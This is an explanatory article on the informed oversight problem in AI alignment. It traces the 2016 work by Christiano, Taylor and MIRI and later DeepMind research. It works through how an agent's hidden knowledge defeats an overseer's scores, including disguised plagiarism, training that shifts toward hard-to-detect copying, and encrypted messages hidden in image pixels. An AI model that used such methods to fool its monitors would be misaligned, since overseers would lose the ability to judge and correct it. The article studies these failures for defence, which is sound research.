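# Informed oversight: scoring an AI agent that knows things its overseer does not

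## Why would an AI system's outputs be scored by an overseer at all?

Informed oversight is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. It can arise when an overseer, who may be a person or another machine, scores each of a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards higher scores. If the system has information about its output that the overseer lacks, the score can be wrong, and training then rewards the wrong thing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the problem in 2016, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, included it in a research agenda the same year.

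The training method is reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, receives an input and produces an output, such as a move in a game or a paragraph of text. It then receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings to make the kinds of outputs that earned high rewards more likely and others less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. In the basic version, nobody shows the agent how to do the task. The trainers convey what they want only through the reward, so the agent learns to produce whatever earns a high one.

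A video game keeps score automatically, but even there a high score may not reflect what the programmers wanted. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a learner that finds a glitch worth many points. It will exploit the glitch and ignore the rest of the game. A more capable learner finds such glitches more easily, so improving the learner can make it less likely to win in the sense that people care about.

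Most work that people want done has no automatic measure of quality. A programmer could score essays with a formula that gives points for length, correct spelling and a wide vocabulary. Good essays would probably score well, but so would several pages of correctly spelt, unusual words with no argument. The formula rewards features that accompany quality in essays written by people, and an agent in training can increase those features without writing better essays. When it first announced the agenda, MIRI (2016) gave the example of a system that has studied a hundred burritos and must make more. Under most objectives, the system will drift towards odd cases such as extremely small burritos, which are cheaper to make and still count as burritos.

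Taylor and colleagues call writing a fully satisfactory general-purpose objective by hand "an impossibly difficult task". They base this judgement on past failures, not a proof, and it concerns objectives far broader than essay marking. For essays, it is enough that a competent reader can recognise a good one without being able to write down the rule she uses. The simplest approach is then to have her score it. Researchers were using human ratings this way well before 2016. In the TAMER framework, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, a person rates a learner's behaviour and the learner acts to gain that person's short-term approval. Daniel and colleagues extended the framework in 2014 so that the learner could choose when to request a rating, and their method outperformed hand-written reward formulas on robot tasks.

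A system could also do without a formula by copying what a person would do. Taylor and colleagues treat imitation as a separate topic and see problems with it. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than the engineering. Also, one standard way to train an imitator uses a second program that tries to distinguish the imitator's answers from human ones. If the second program can assess grammar but not content, the imitator learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are true. This procedure therefore also relies on a judge, and the learner improves only in ways the judge can detect.

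### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed basing an agent's whole design on the overseer's judgement. His definition, in *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, has the agent pick the action *a* that maximises *V(a)*, which is how good the human operator would consider *a* on reflection. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles that several alignment researchers used. In the article, which dates from November 2015, Christiano looks back on about a year of thinking, so the original idea dates from late 2014.

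Most writing on AI risk had assumed a rival design, the goal-directed agent. Its builders specify what a good state of the world would be, and the agent chooses each action for its distant consequences. Taylor and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell on two problems with this design. The goal is unlikely to match human values exactly, and almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to keep itself running and acquire resources. An approval-directed agent instead chooses, at each step, the available action that the overseer would rate most highly. It doesn't need a goal that extends beyond that step. The overseer does the long-range planning and may approve of a step because of where she thinks it leads.

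Christiano hoped that such an agent's failures would also be milder. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent does careless work, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal may work hard against its users and have reason to hide the error. The drawback is that the agent takes only steps that also look good to the overseer, so it gets no credit for a brilliant plan that she cannot follow. Christiano's answer was to begin with a simple agent and a human overseer and to strengthen both together, always keeping the overseer somewhat ahead. This is why the 2016 texts assume that the overseer is more capable than the agent, an assumption that later retellings often reverse.

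He also described a version that he stressed programmers could start writing immediately. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a learner proposes each action, and ninety-nine times in a hundred the system carries it out without review. Otherwise, a second learner examines the proposal and may challenge it. If it does, the human operator gives the first learner plus one or minus one, depending on whether the proposal seems good, and the second learner plus one or minus one, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate. The system drops the challenged action and asks for another. Because only reviewed proposals earn scores, the first learner in effect chooses every action as if it will be reviewed.

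Before the operator scores a proposal, she can have other agents of the same design look for faults in it. Christiano's scheme requires three things: this help must make her, in effect, as capable a judge as those agents; systems must be able to explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them; and no learner can be able to discover bad proposals that withstand criticism. He did not claim to have secured any of the three. Explanation already looked hard for existing systems. He observed that it seems much easier to train a program to fly a drone by rewarding good flights than to train it to explain to a person why a particular motor command suits a particular moment.

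Approval-directed agents belong to a wider family that Christiano called act-based agents, which serve what their users want in the short term. Christiano noted under his Arbital article on act-based agents that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, objected to the article's optimism about how robust such systems would be.

This design depends on the overseer's scores. Taylor and colleagues say it relies on the assumption that an overseer who is smarter than the agent can judge it well enough, as when a person with plenty of time to think scores a simple reinforcement learner. They argue that this isn't true in general. For example, a machine might copy a novel, and a reader more intelligent than the machine might not be able to tell that it was copied.

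### The documents of 2016

Christiano published "Adequate oversight" on 21 February 2016 and "The informed oversight problem" on 1 March, the date shown on the second post's page on Medium, a blogging site. The reference list in MIRI's agenda dates the second post to 1 April, but that is too late, because jessicat's encyclopedia-style entry *Informed oversight* (2016), last edited on 24 March, already lists the post as further reading.

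That entry, also available as Arbital's *Informed oversight*, is the third document. Jessica Taylor, who went on to lead MIRI's agenda, presumably wrote it. It is short and more formal than Christiano's posts. It describes a strong overseer and a weak agent, and presents the difficulty of scoring the agent correctly as a serious obstacle for approval-directed agents and other approaches based on reinforcement learning.

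On 4 May, MIRI announced that half of its research team would spend at least the next year on eight problems in machine learning. The second was informed oversight, then framed as how to train a learner to output an action together with a "report" that would help a human evaluate the action. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the finished paper on 27 July. By then informed oversight was third on the list, and the question had broadened to how to train a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. The report, which was only one possible solution, was no longer part of the problem statement and had moved to the suggestions for further research.

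In a strategy update of 5 August, MIRI (2016) named Taylor as the agenda's leader and confirmed that it would divide its time between this work and its 2014 programme. The 2014 programme was meant to produce a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning, without assuming what advanced AI would look like. The new agenda concerned what would happen if systems much like existing machine learning became very capable, and training on scores is a natural part of that question.

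In the agenda, MIRI placed informed oversight between two extremes. One was a superhuman system acting entirely on its own, for which strong safety guarantees would be uniquely hard to obtain. The other was a system no smarter than its users, which does only what they would do or would tell it to do. Informed oversight was a more moderate way to keep people involved, in which the system chooses its own actions and helps its operators understand the reasons for them.

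Taylor and colleagues reject any method that depends on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of a particular strategy, because the method would fail on a more capable successor. They wanted guarantees such as that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. An overseer who catches most bad outputs would fall well short of that standard.

The topic is largely Christiano's, although he did not co-write the agenda. Taylor and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgments for seeding many of the initial ideas, and single out informed oversight and imitation as problems he strongly influenced.

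### How it differs from scalable oversight

Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out in June 2016, a month before MIRI's agenda. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, led that work. It includes a problem with a similar name, scalable oversight, which many readers have since treated as the same problem as informed oversight.

In their paper's abstract, Amodei and colleagues describe their problem as an objective that is "too expensive to evaluate frequently". A person can judge each output well enough, but her time costs money and the agent produces far more than she can look at. The research task is to get good behaviour from a few judgements. Taylor and colleagues call informed oversight "slightly different". In their problem, the system is complex and potentially deceptive, and feedback need not be expensive.

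Marking essays shows how scalable oversight differs from informed oversight. A teacher with ten thousand essays and time to read only a hundred has a problem of scalable oversight, which more teachers would solve. A teacher who reads every essay carefully but can't tell that one was copied from an obscure book has a problem of informed oversight. More teachers wouldn't help if they didn't know the book either, because they would give the essay the same wrong mark.

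MIRI treated the two problems as related but distinct. In a chart comparing the agendas, it linked them with a sign for similarities that could be very rough, and reserved the equals sign for cases where two names stood for one concept. The boundary between the problems is less sharp than their definitions suggest. With unlimited time, the teacher could compare the essay with every book in print, so part of her difficulty in detecting copied work is a lack of time and money. More of either would not reveal some other hidden features, such as an encrypted message in the pixels of a picture. An overseer without the key could not tell that picture from an innocent one.

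## What problem did the 2016 texts state, and which side did they take to be stronger?

Christiano's "The informed oversight problem" describes an agent *A* that receives an input *x* and produces an output *y* = *A(x)*. If the task is essay writing, *x* is the question and *y* is the essay. The output's true value, *U(x, y)*, is how good it is by the user's standards. An overseer *B* examines the input and the output and gives a score, *B(x, y)*, between 0 and 1. Training pushes the agent towards outputs with high scores. The problem is to choose the scores so that an agent that pursues them will maximise *U* "to the best of A's ability".

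The scoring fails only when the agent could have produced a better output, judging by everything it knew, and the scores led it to produce a worse one. The scoring hasn't failed if a weak agent writes a dull essay because it can't write a better one, or if a careful essay contains an error that nobody could have found.

Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has beliefs" about a subject if it can make predictions or answer questions about it. "Know" has the same limited meaning here, so a program doesn't need anything like a human mind to know that a figure in an essay it wrote is invented.

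Christiano's assumptions favour the overseer:

- The overseer is aligned with the user. It wants *U* to be high and has no purposes of its own that would distort the scores.
- The overseer is strictly more powerful than the agent and better informed.
- Training works, in that the agent really does learn to produce outputs that score highly.
- Cost doesn't matter. The overseer can take as long as it likes over each output and use any tools that are available.

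The last assumption separates the problem from scalable oversight, where the whole difficulty is a shortage of judgements. Christiano didn't expect anyone to run such a resource-intensive process in practice, and he left it to other methods to reduce the resources needed. He was asking whether an honest, capable and unhurried overseer could still give the wrong scores.

### Why a better-informed overseer seems to be enough

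Suppose the overseer gives each output the score it expects the output to deserve, given everything the overseer knows. The agent can't predict this score exactly, because the overseer knows things the agent doesn't. But the agent can still work out what score to expect on average, and it will choose its output accordingly.

Suppose an agent can submit one of two essays to a teacher. The bold essay defends a surprising claim that the agent thinks is 70 per cent likely to be true. This essay is worth 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The cautious essay surveys the evidence without taking a side and is worth 0.6 either way. By the agent's estimate, the bold essay has an expected value of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, so it is the better choice.

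The teacher knows the subject well enough to tell whether the claim is true, so she will give the bold essay 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. The agent thinks 0.9 has a 70 per cent chance, so its expected score for the bold essay is also 0.72, compared with 0.6 for the cautious one. An agent that cares only about its score will submit the bold essay, just as it would if it cared only about true value.

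The teacher doesn't have to be certain for this to work. Suppose she only has better evidence than the agent, and it will leave her 90 per cent sure of the claim in two cases out of three and 30 per cent sure otherwise. She will then score the bold essay 0.84 or 0.48, so the agent's expected score is again 0.72 (2/3 × 0.84 + 1/3 × 0.48).

Behind these sums is a standard result in probability theory, the law of iterated expectations. Write *F* for everything the agent knows and *G* for everything the overseer knows. The overseer's score is E[*U* | *G*], the average value of *U* given *G*. If *G* contains everything in *F*, and the two parties started from the same prior (the same probabilities before either had seen any evidence), then

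E[ E[*U* | *G*] | *F* ] = E[*U* | *F*].

The left side is the score the agent expects, and the right side is the true value it expects. Since the two are equal for every output the agent might consider, the output with the highest expected score also has the highest expected true value. The overseer therefore gets the agent's best effort without telling it what *U* is.

Everyday reasoning follows the law too. A person who is sure that a better-informed friend will recommend a restaurant already has a reason to think well of it. If she expects her friend, who has all her evidence and more, to rate it more highly than she does, she should raise her own rating now.

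jessicat states the condition more briefly: the score must be an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to the agent. An estimate is efficient relative to someone who can't predict in which direction it is wrong. Most investors are in this position with a share price. They know that the price is probably wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low, so they can't profit from the error. An agent that can't predict the overseer's errors can't profit from them either.

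Christiano noted that if the overseer and the agent have different priors, the overseer might know everything the agent knows and still draw a different conclusion. Suppose the teacher has seen all the agent's evidence but gives the surprising claim only a 40 per cent chance. She will then score the bold essay at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. An agent that can predict this will submit the cautious essay, even though it believes the bold one is better. If the teacher has the better judgement, this may be harmless or even what the user wants. But the agent is now acting on the overseer's opinion of *U* rather than its own, so the equation no longer guarantees its best effort.

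### Where the argument fails

The equation needs *G* to contain everything in *F*. Christiano's assumption that the overseer is better informed appears to provide this, but "better informed" can mean knowing more on the whole or knowing at least as much on every point that affects the score. The argument requires the second meaning. A doctor who knows far more medicine than her patient, but doesn't know whether he took his tablets, is better informed only in the first sense.

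An agent will usually know something about its own output that its overseer does not. According to Christiano, this is because the computation that produced the output is evidence about how good the output is, and the overseer may have no access to that computation. In jessicat's words, the agent "may think thoughts B does not in the course of selecting *y*". The overseer could be better than the agent at every task and still lack this information.

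In the essay example, suppose the agent finds no figure to support its bold claim and makes one up. An essay with an invented figure is worth only 0.2, whether or not its claim is true. The teacher finds the figure plausible and scores the essay as before, so the agent still expects a score of 0.72 for it and 0.6 for the cautious essay. The cautious essay now has the higher true value, but training on the scores will push the agent to submit the bold one.

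The teacher may know that agents sometimes invent figures, and she can lower her scores for all bold essays to allow for it. If she thinks that one bold essay in ten contains an invented figure, the agent's expected score for a bold essay falls to 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.67. That is still more than the 0.6 it expects for the cautious essay, so the agent still does better by inventing a figure, and an honest essay with a genuine figure now loses marks because other essays are dishonest. If she thinks that more than about 23% of bold essays contain invented figures, the expected score falls below 0.6. The agent then stops writing bold essays, including the honest ones that would have been its best work. No level of general suspicion fixes the problem, because honest and dishonest bold essays look the same to her and have to get the same score.

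She could go further and refuse to give a high score to anything she can't fully verify. This would stop the invented figures, but it would also teach the agent to avoid every method that works for reasons she can't trace. Much of a capable system's usefulness may come from such methods.

jessicat gives a purer example, in which the agent has seen nothing that the overseer hasn't. The task is to fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and the answer is good if some complete solution contains it. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over a part of its solution. The overseer is the better solver and can produce solutions of its own, but most of these don't match the agent's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution. (The puzzle has to be very large and have many solutions. A newspaper Sudoku has one, and a computer can find it at once.)

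In the Sudoku example, both parties start from the same grid. In textbook probability theory, anyone who has the grid also knows everything that follows from it, so the agent would know nothing extra. Real agents and overseers have to work out what follows, and each will have worked out things the other hasn't. *F* and *G* therefore have to include the results of each party's computations as well as the facts each has observed. This makes the condition much harder to meet, because the overseer would have to reach every relevant conclusion that the agent reached in producing the output.

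In "Adequate oversight", Christiano described a worse case, in which the agent discovers that a particular output will score highly although it is not good. An agent that invents a figure knows something about the essay that the teacher doesn't, but in this case the agent's extra knowledge is about how she scores. Suppose it finds that she gives 0.95 to any essay that praises her own early research, however bad the rest is. Such an essay may be worth 0.1, but it will score higher than both the bold essay and the cautious one, and the agent has a reason to look for more weaknesses of the same kind. This is a form of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score without delivering what the score was meant to measure.

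An overseer that is very accurate on average can still be vulnerable to this. Suppose the teacher would mark 999 of a thousand possible drafts exactly right but give 0.95 to the remaining one, which is worthless. Her average error is less than a thousandth of a mark. Yet an agent that compares all thousand drafts and submits the one with the highest expected score will submit the worthless one, unless another draft deserves more than 0.95. An agent that can search through more drafts is more likely to find such an error if one exists, so an overseer accurate enough for one agent may not be accurate enough for its successor.

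### The overseer is the stronger party

The 2016 texts treat the overseer as the stronger party and say that these failures can still occur. People often retell informed oversight the other way round, as the problem of a weak overseer who faces a stronger agent. Christiano assumes an overseer strictly more powerful than the agent. jessicat labels the two parties "strong agent B" and "weak agent A", and says that oversight can be difficult "even if the first agent is smarter than the second agent". Taylor and colleagues allow that their novel-copying machine may be "quite a bit less intelligent than a human" by many measures. They credit Christiano with the point that "it is not sufficient for the human to be more clever than the system", because some bad actions, such as plagiarism, are easier to carry out than to detect.

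The 2016 texts assumed that the overseer was more capable than the agent, because Christiano planned to strengthen both together and keep the overseer ahead. Their argument shows that staying ahead would not be enough. A reader who knows only the retold version would miss this and might conclude that a more capable overseer would solve the problem.

The retold version does describe a real and harder problem. A weaker overseer still lacks the information the agent picked up while producing the output, and she may also be unable to use it if someone gives it to her. A teacher who learns that a figure is invented knows what to do about it, but a person given the full reasoning behind a chess computer's move may be no better able to judge the move.

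MIRI's agenda leads towards this harder case but doesn't define the problem by it. Taylor and colleagues want methods that will keep working for far more capable successors. They cite Christiano's argument that if alignment methods can't keep up with the systems' intelligence, a large gap will open between what people can do with those systems safely and what they can do efficiently. A system far more capable than those of 2016 need not be more capable than its overseer, if the overseer has improved too. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that existing work on making systems transparent had not dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its human supervisors or get round their efforts. The overseer can't be assumed to have the advantage over such a system.

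Much of the later work assumes that the overseer is weaker than the AI system it supervises. One example is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety approach that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2025. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say that they see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI systems at human level, and that supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. Their example is a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which had beaten the best human players.

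Shah and colleagues keep the name "informed oversight" for the principle that two conditions would be enough to rule out a system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. The conditions are knowing everything the system "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always being correct in endorsing those outputs. Their "amplified oversight" is a less ambitious version that applies to one input and one output at a time. Its goal is for a human to judge a superhuman system's output and give feedback as good as she could give if she understood all the reasons the system produced it and "had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision".

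In this definition, understanding all the reasons corresponds to the information missing in Christiano's version of the problem. He assumed unlimited reflection from the start by making the overseer more powerful than the agent. When the overseer is weaker than the agent, researchers have to supply both, and Shah and colleagues propose to do so largely with help from the AI systems themselves. They say they don't know whether informed oversight will work in practice, and they don't rule out that nobody can effectively oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

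They also interpret a system's knowledge broadly, to include biases that it acquired in training and can't put into words, much like people's unconscious biases. An overseer therefore wouldn't learn everything she needed by asking the system for its reasons. However, the principle leaves out harm that the system itself couldn't foresee, such as harm from a new chemical compound whose destructive properties nobody predicted. Christiano's phrase about the best of the agent's ability sets the same limit.

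In some present-day work, neither side is clearly stronger. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, describe amplified oversight as combining humans and AI to supervise systems even as those systems surpass human experts. They studied fact-checking of AI outputs, which people already find difficult. Using human ratings for some items and AI ratings for others, depending on the AI rater's confidence, gave better results than using either alone. This suggests each rater got some items right that the other got wrong. If so, neither knew everything the other knew, and the condition behind Christiano's equation would fail whichever of them acted as overseer.

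A mathematical treatment, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), considers how much an overseer can achieve without understanding everything. It describes each output by a list of features and their strengths. Under amplified oversight, the overseer's beliefs about the features are correct for every output, and her feedback leaves no ambiguity about what she values. If she correctly understands only some outputs, her judgements of these determine the value of all the others if and only if the features of every other output are a weighted combination of features found among the outputs she understands. For example, if the essays she understands vary in both clarity and accuracy, someone could work out from her marks how much weight she gives to each, and use those weights to mark an essay she can't follow. But if none of the essays she understands contains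 an invented figure, her marks carry no information about how much to deduct for one.

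## What does the plagiarism example show?

Christiano's main example of a score that goes wrong is copying. In "The informed oversight problem", an agent asked to write novel critical analyses could instead submit one that somebody else has already written. Saunders makes the example more specific in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, which proposes a solution to the problem. The agent can draw on a large library, but the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books when scoring each analysis.

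In MIRI's version, Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write original novels by training on human ones. If the system plagiarises one of them, a simple rewriting scheme could hide the copying from a text search. A human judge would still recognise it if she read the two novels side by side, but she would have to know which novel the system had copied.

Copied text may reach the output differently in each version of the example. An agent in a library opens books, so the overseer could use a log of those books to decide where to look for the source. The novel-writing system may have absorbed a whole book during training and reproduce it from its parameters, in which case there is no such log.

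In both versions, the overseer can judge quality much more easily than originality. A good critic can tell from the text alone whether an argument holds together or a scene drags. Originality depends on how the text compares with every earlier one, and the overseer doesn't have most of those in front of her. If the one book that the agent copied had never existed, the same text would be original, so she can't establish originality just by reading the text more skilfully.

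Copying also takes much less work than finding the source. Suppose the library holds 10,000 novels and the judge needs ten hours to compare the new novel with one of them. A full check would take her 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years, while the agent had to copy only one book. Christiano allowed the overseer to do far more work on each output than the agent does. But a full check takes more work as the library grows, while copying takes the same amount, so any fixed advantage will be too small if the library is large enough.

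Technology can make checking less work. With a search index, a computer can look up an exact phrase in millions of books within moments, so word-for-word copying is easy to catch. The agent can defeat the index by rewording the text. A better index might match plots or lines of argument, and the agent would then need to rewrite more thoroughly. Rewording has a limit as a disguise, because a book that has been reworked thoroughly enough is a new book. But many kinds of disguised copies fall short of that limit, take less effort than original work, and won't be found by an index.

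### When copying pays

Suppose the agent's best honest work scores 0.6, and a polished copy scores 0.9 if the overseer doesn't notice the copying and 0 if she does. If she catches copies with probability *p*, the expected score of a copy is 0.9 × (1 − *p*), which is higher than the honest score whenever *p* is below one third. For example, a copy's expected score is 0.81 if the chance of being caught is 10%, but 0.54 if the chance is 40%.

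The threshold depends on how good the agent's honest work is. If that work would score 0.3, copying gives a higher expected score as long as the chance of being caught is below two thirds, but if it would score 0.8, the chance has to be below one ninth. Making an agent better at the real task therefore makes copying less attractive, unless the agent also gets better at disguising copies.

An overseer who compares each submission with randomly chosen books must cover a third of the library to reach the one-third threshold. That is about 3,300 comparisons per submission for a corpus of 10,000 novels and over 330,000 for a library of a million books. A well-read overseer will instead choose likely sources, which she can guess from the style and subject. Being more capable than the agent helps her here, but how much depends on which book the agent copied.

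Her average success at catching copies can mislead her. Suppose she recognises 95% of copies from famous books but only 5% of copies from obscure ones. A copy of a famous book then has an expected score of 0.045, and a copy of an obscure book 0.855. Training will eliminate copying from famous books and encourage copying from obscure ones. She will catch many copies at first and then very few, and could easily conclude that the agent has stopped copying.

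None of this requires the agent to want or plan to deceive anyone, or to have any representation of the overseer. Suppose that early in training one essay in a hundred copies heavily from an existing text, because the agent's outputs vary. Suppose also that a very simple training method makes each kind of essay more common in proportion to its average score. With a 10% chance of being caught, copied essays average 0.81 and honest ones 0.6, so each round of training multiplies the ratio of copied to honest essays by 1.35. After ten rounds, about 17% of the essays are copies, and after twenty, about 80% are. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also favour outputs that have scored well.

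Saunders proposes making the penalty larger as detection becomes less likely. He takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who applied it to criminal punishment in 1789. The overseer needs only a method that has any chance above zero of catching forbidden outputs. For plagiarism, she can draw some books from the library at random and compare them with the essay. If she finds copying, she gives a negative reward inversely proportional to the chance of finding it.

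With a 1% chance of detection, a copy scores 0.9 99% of the time, which contributes 0.891 to its expected score. Any penalty larger than 89.1 makes the expected score negative, so even submitting worthless original work would be better than copying. The overseer doesn't have to get better at spotting copies, as long as she knows roughly how likely she is to miss one.

For this to work, Saunders says, the overseer must be able to describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the forbidden output, and the agent must correctly model how the penalties work. A reinforcement learner would normally learn about penalties by receiving them. If the chance of detection is one in a thousand, the agent will submit about a thousand copies, on average, before its first penalty, and until then every copy earns 0.9. With a penalty of 1,000, the rewards for copying vary so widely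 that the agent would need roughly 100,000 copied essays to estimate their average to within 0.1. An agent that could work out the expected penalty without experiencing it would avoid this problem, but training on scores doesn't by itself produce such an agent.

Saunders also points out that large penalties distort honest work. Suppose an agent can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. So many books discuss Shakespeare that the agent is more likely to repeat one by accident, so it chooses the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. An agent that is unsure whether its output is forbidden also has a reason to prefer outputs whose faults, if any, would be especially hard to detect. He suggests basing the penalty on a lower estimate of the chance of detection, which he says would reduce this behaviour but not eliminate it.

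### Which hidden facts can an agent prove?

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why this matters for reinforcement learning, gives Sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle takes a long time, but anyone can check a completed grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes. If all tasks were like this, a merely competent overseer could score an agent reliably. jessicat chose examples of the opposite kind, where a solution is easy to produce but hard to check.

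Her partial Sudoku shows how small the difference between the two can be. The agent takes the part it hands over from a full solution. The overseer can't check that part by itself, but can confirm at once that it is good if the agent also shows the full solution.

jessicat's other examples use a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a function widely used in computer security, turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The same text always gives the same string, and the string looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a string to a text that produces it, other than trying one text after another.

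In one example, a string is good if it comes from applying the function to some text that begins with 111. The agent chooses the rest of the text, applies the function and submits the result. The overseer sees 256 ones and zeros that look like any others, so she can't give the agent a higher score than she would give a random string. If the agent also reveals the text, the overseer can apply the function to it herself, get the same string, and know the output is good.

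The other example reverses the standard, so a string is good if it does *not* come from any text made of 111 followed by a short ending. The agent is supposed to generate the string at random. An agent that cheated could prove its string is bad by revealing the text it used, but an honest agent has nothing similar to reveal to prove its string is good. To show that no such text exists, someone would have to try every short ending, and there are more than 10³⁸ of them if "short" means up to 128 ones and zeros.

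A commenter under jessicat's entry described this difference in general terms. In the partial Sudoku and the example of the string made from a text, a good output has a short proof that it is good, and the agent can easily be led to supply that proof because it is rewarded for doing so. In the random string example, a good output has no short proof that it is good, but a bad output has a short proof that it is bad.

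Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has names for these two situations. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and to co-NP if every "no" has one. Whether a partial Sudoku can be completed is an NP question, and whether a string contains no short hidden text is a co-NP question. Most researchers believe the two classes are different. If they are right, some questions have short proofs for only one of the two answers, and an overseer can't expect to solve this problem by finding a cleverer kind of proof.

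As with the random string, there is a short proof of only one answer: the source text proves that the agent copied, but nothing short proves that it didn't. An honest author can produce her notes and drafts as some evidence of original work, but an agent that can write a novel can also write drafts for it. The overseer therefore can't refuse to reward every novel that lacks proof of originality, because she would reject the honest novels too. She needs evidence that a novel was copied, but the agent lowers its score by giving her that evidence.

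By contrast, the invented figure in the bold essay is much easier to deal with than it seemed. The agent can cite a source for a genuine figure, so the teacher can refuse credit for any figure without a reference and look up the references she gets. Inventing figures then no longer helps the agent, and an honest agent only has to spend time citing its sources. A single essay can therefore have two hidden features, only one of which the agent can be asked to rule out. The commenter likewise expected realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides.

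In another of the 2016 examples, which Taylor and colleagues call "somewhat less plausible" than the novels, one system has to generate pictures of cats and another has to make sure that the pictures don't contain messages to a third party. A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers, and nobody can see the difference if a number changes from 142 to 143, so the last binary digit of every number can carry part of a message. A picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels has three million such digits, enough to hold a short novel.

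The message is encrypted with a third party's public key, so it can be read only with the matching private key. The agent and the overseer both have the public key, but neither has the private one. Taylor and colleagues assume that the last digits of an innocent picture would be uniformly random. A well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the private key, so the overseer can't distinguish the two kinds of picture, even if it is more intelligent than the agent. According to jessicat, the overseer therefore has to give both the same score, so the agent either gets no reward for leaving messages out or gets a reward for pictures that contain them.

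The argument concerns only what an overseer can detect, so a system's reason for sending a message doesn't matter. Again, the system can give a short proof only if its output is bad. It can't prove that it hid nothing, but if it hid a message, it could reveal the message and the random numbers it used to encrypt it, and the overseer could repeat the encryption and get the same digits.

Even if the overseer can't detect a hidden message in the picture, it could destroy any message in the last digits by replacing them with random ones of its own before anyone else sees the picture. jessicat considers a similar remedy for the random string, giving the agent a reason to generate it in a provably random way, but she doubts that this would work for very different problems. Random digits are as good as any others at the end of a pixel value, but no overseer can make a plagiarized novel original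 by replacing parts of it at random. Taylor and colleagues were looking for a general strategy because a system's behaviour could differ from what its operators intended in many ways that are hard to detect.

### The oracle model

Christiano reduced the problem to a toy model in which intelligence plays almost no part. The agent and the overseer can both query an oracle, a black box that returns a fixed answer to each string. The answers follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to query the oracle, and each party has a limited number of queries. The agent receives an input and is supposed to produce a string of its own. It can cheat by picking a random string, sending it to the oracle with the input in a single query, and submitting the oracle's answer.

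The oracle corresponds to the library, and the agent's random string to a shelf number. The agent can cheat with a single query, but to catch it, the overseer has to find the same string among all the possible ones, and the answer gives her no clue which it is.

Suppose the agent picks a string of 60 ones and zeros, and the oracle's answers are 120 digits long. The agent could have picked any of about 10¹⁸ strings, so an overseer who can make a billion queries for the agent's one has about one chance in a billion of finding the right string. She would need almost 4 × 10¹⁷ queries to catch the agent a third of the time, the rate at which copying stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example. An honest agent would almost never be falsely accused, because a random string of 120 ones and zeros has only about one chance in 10¹⁸ of being one of the oracle's answers to that input.

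The one-way-function example has the same structure, but it relies on an unproven belief that the function is hard to reverse. In the oracle model, the difficulty follows from counting, because each query rules out only one possible string, however the overseer chooses her queries. Her other abilities don't help, and even being able to make many more queries than the agent isn't enough. The oracle model is the clearest demonstration in the 2016 work that an overseer can be much stronger than the agent and still unable to score it correctly.

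The plagiarism example is also a hard test for proposed solutions. Saunders applies his penalty scheme to the model by having the overseer pick a string at random, consult the oracle and compare the answer with the agent's output. In theory, this makes cheating a losing strategy. But with 60-digit strings and one query per output, the penalty would have to be about 10¹⁸, and an agent would almost certainly never receive it during training.

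*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* contains a different proposal, which is to reward the agent for the entropy, or unpredictability, of its outputs. The reasoning is that an agent usually has many outputs that the overseer would score highly, some of which are secretly bad, and it may settle on a bad one. If its reward also rises with entropy, its best strategy is to spread its outputs over all the high-scoring ones.

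In the oracle model, an honest agent's strings would have 120 binary digits of entropy and a cheat's only 60, because the oracle's answer depends entirely on the 60 digits that the agent chose. A correct measurement of entropy would therefore favour the honest agent. But Christiano replied that a second system trained to estimate the entropy would fail for the same reason as the overseer. It couldn't distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so it couldn't penalise an agent for producing only bad ones without penalising good ones too. He thought that an agent trained this way might well give the oracle random strings and submit the answers.

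He also objected that spreading outputs widely helps only if bad ones are rare. A good plan may have to satisfy many constraints, while a plan with a subtle flaw in one step may leave a lot of freedom in the others. Most high-scoring plans would then be bad, and an agent that chooses evenly among them would usually choose a bad one. The discussion led to a revised proposal in which the agent would generate its output by reversible steps so that the entropy could be calculated. Its proposer accepted that this wouldn't work for the one-way-function example.

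### Does it matter whether art is original?

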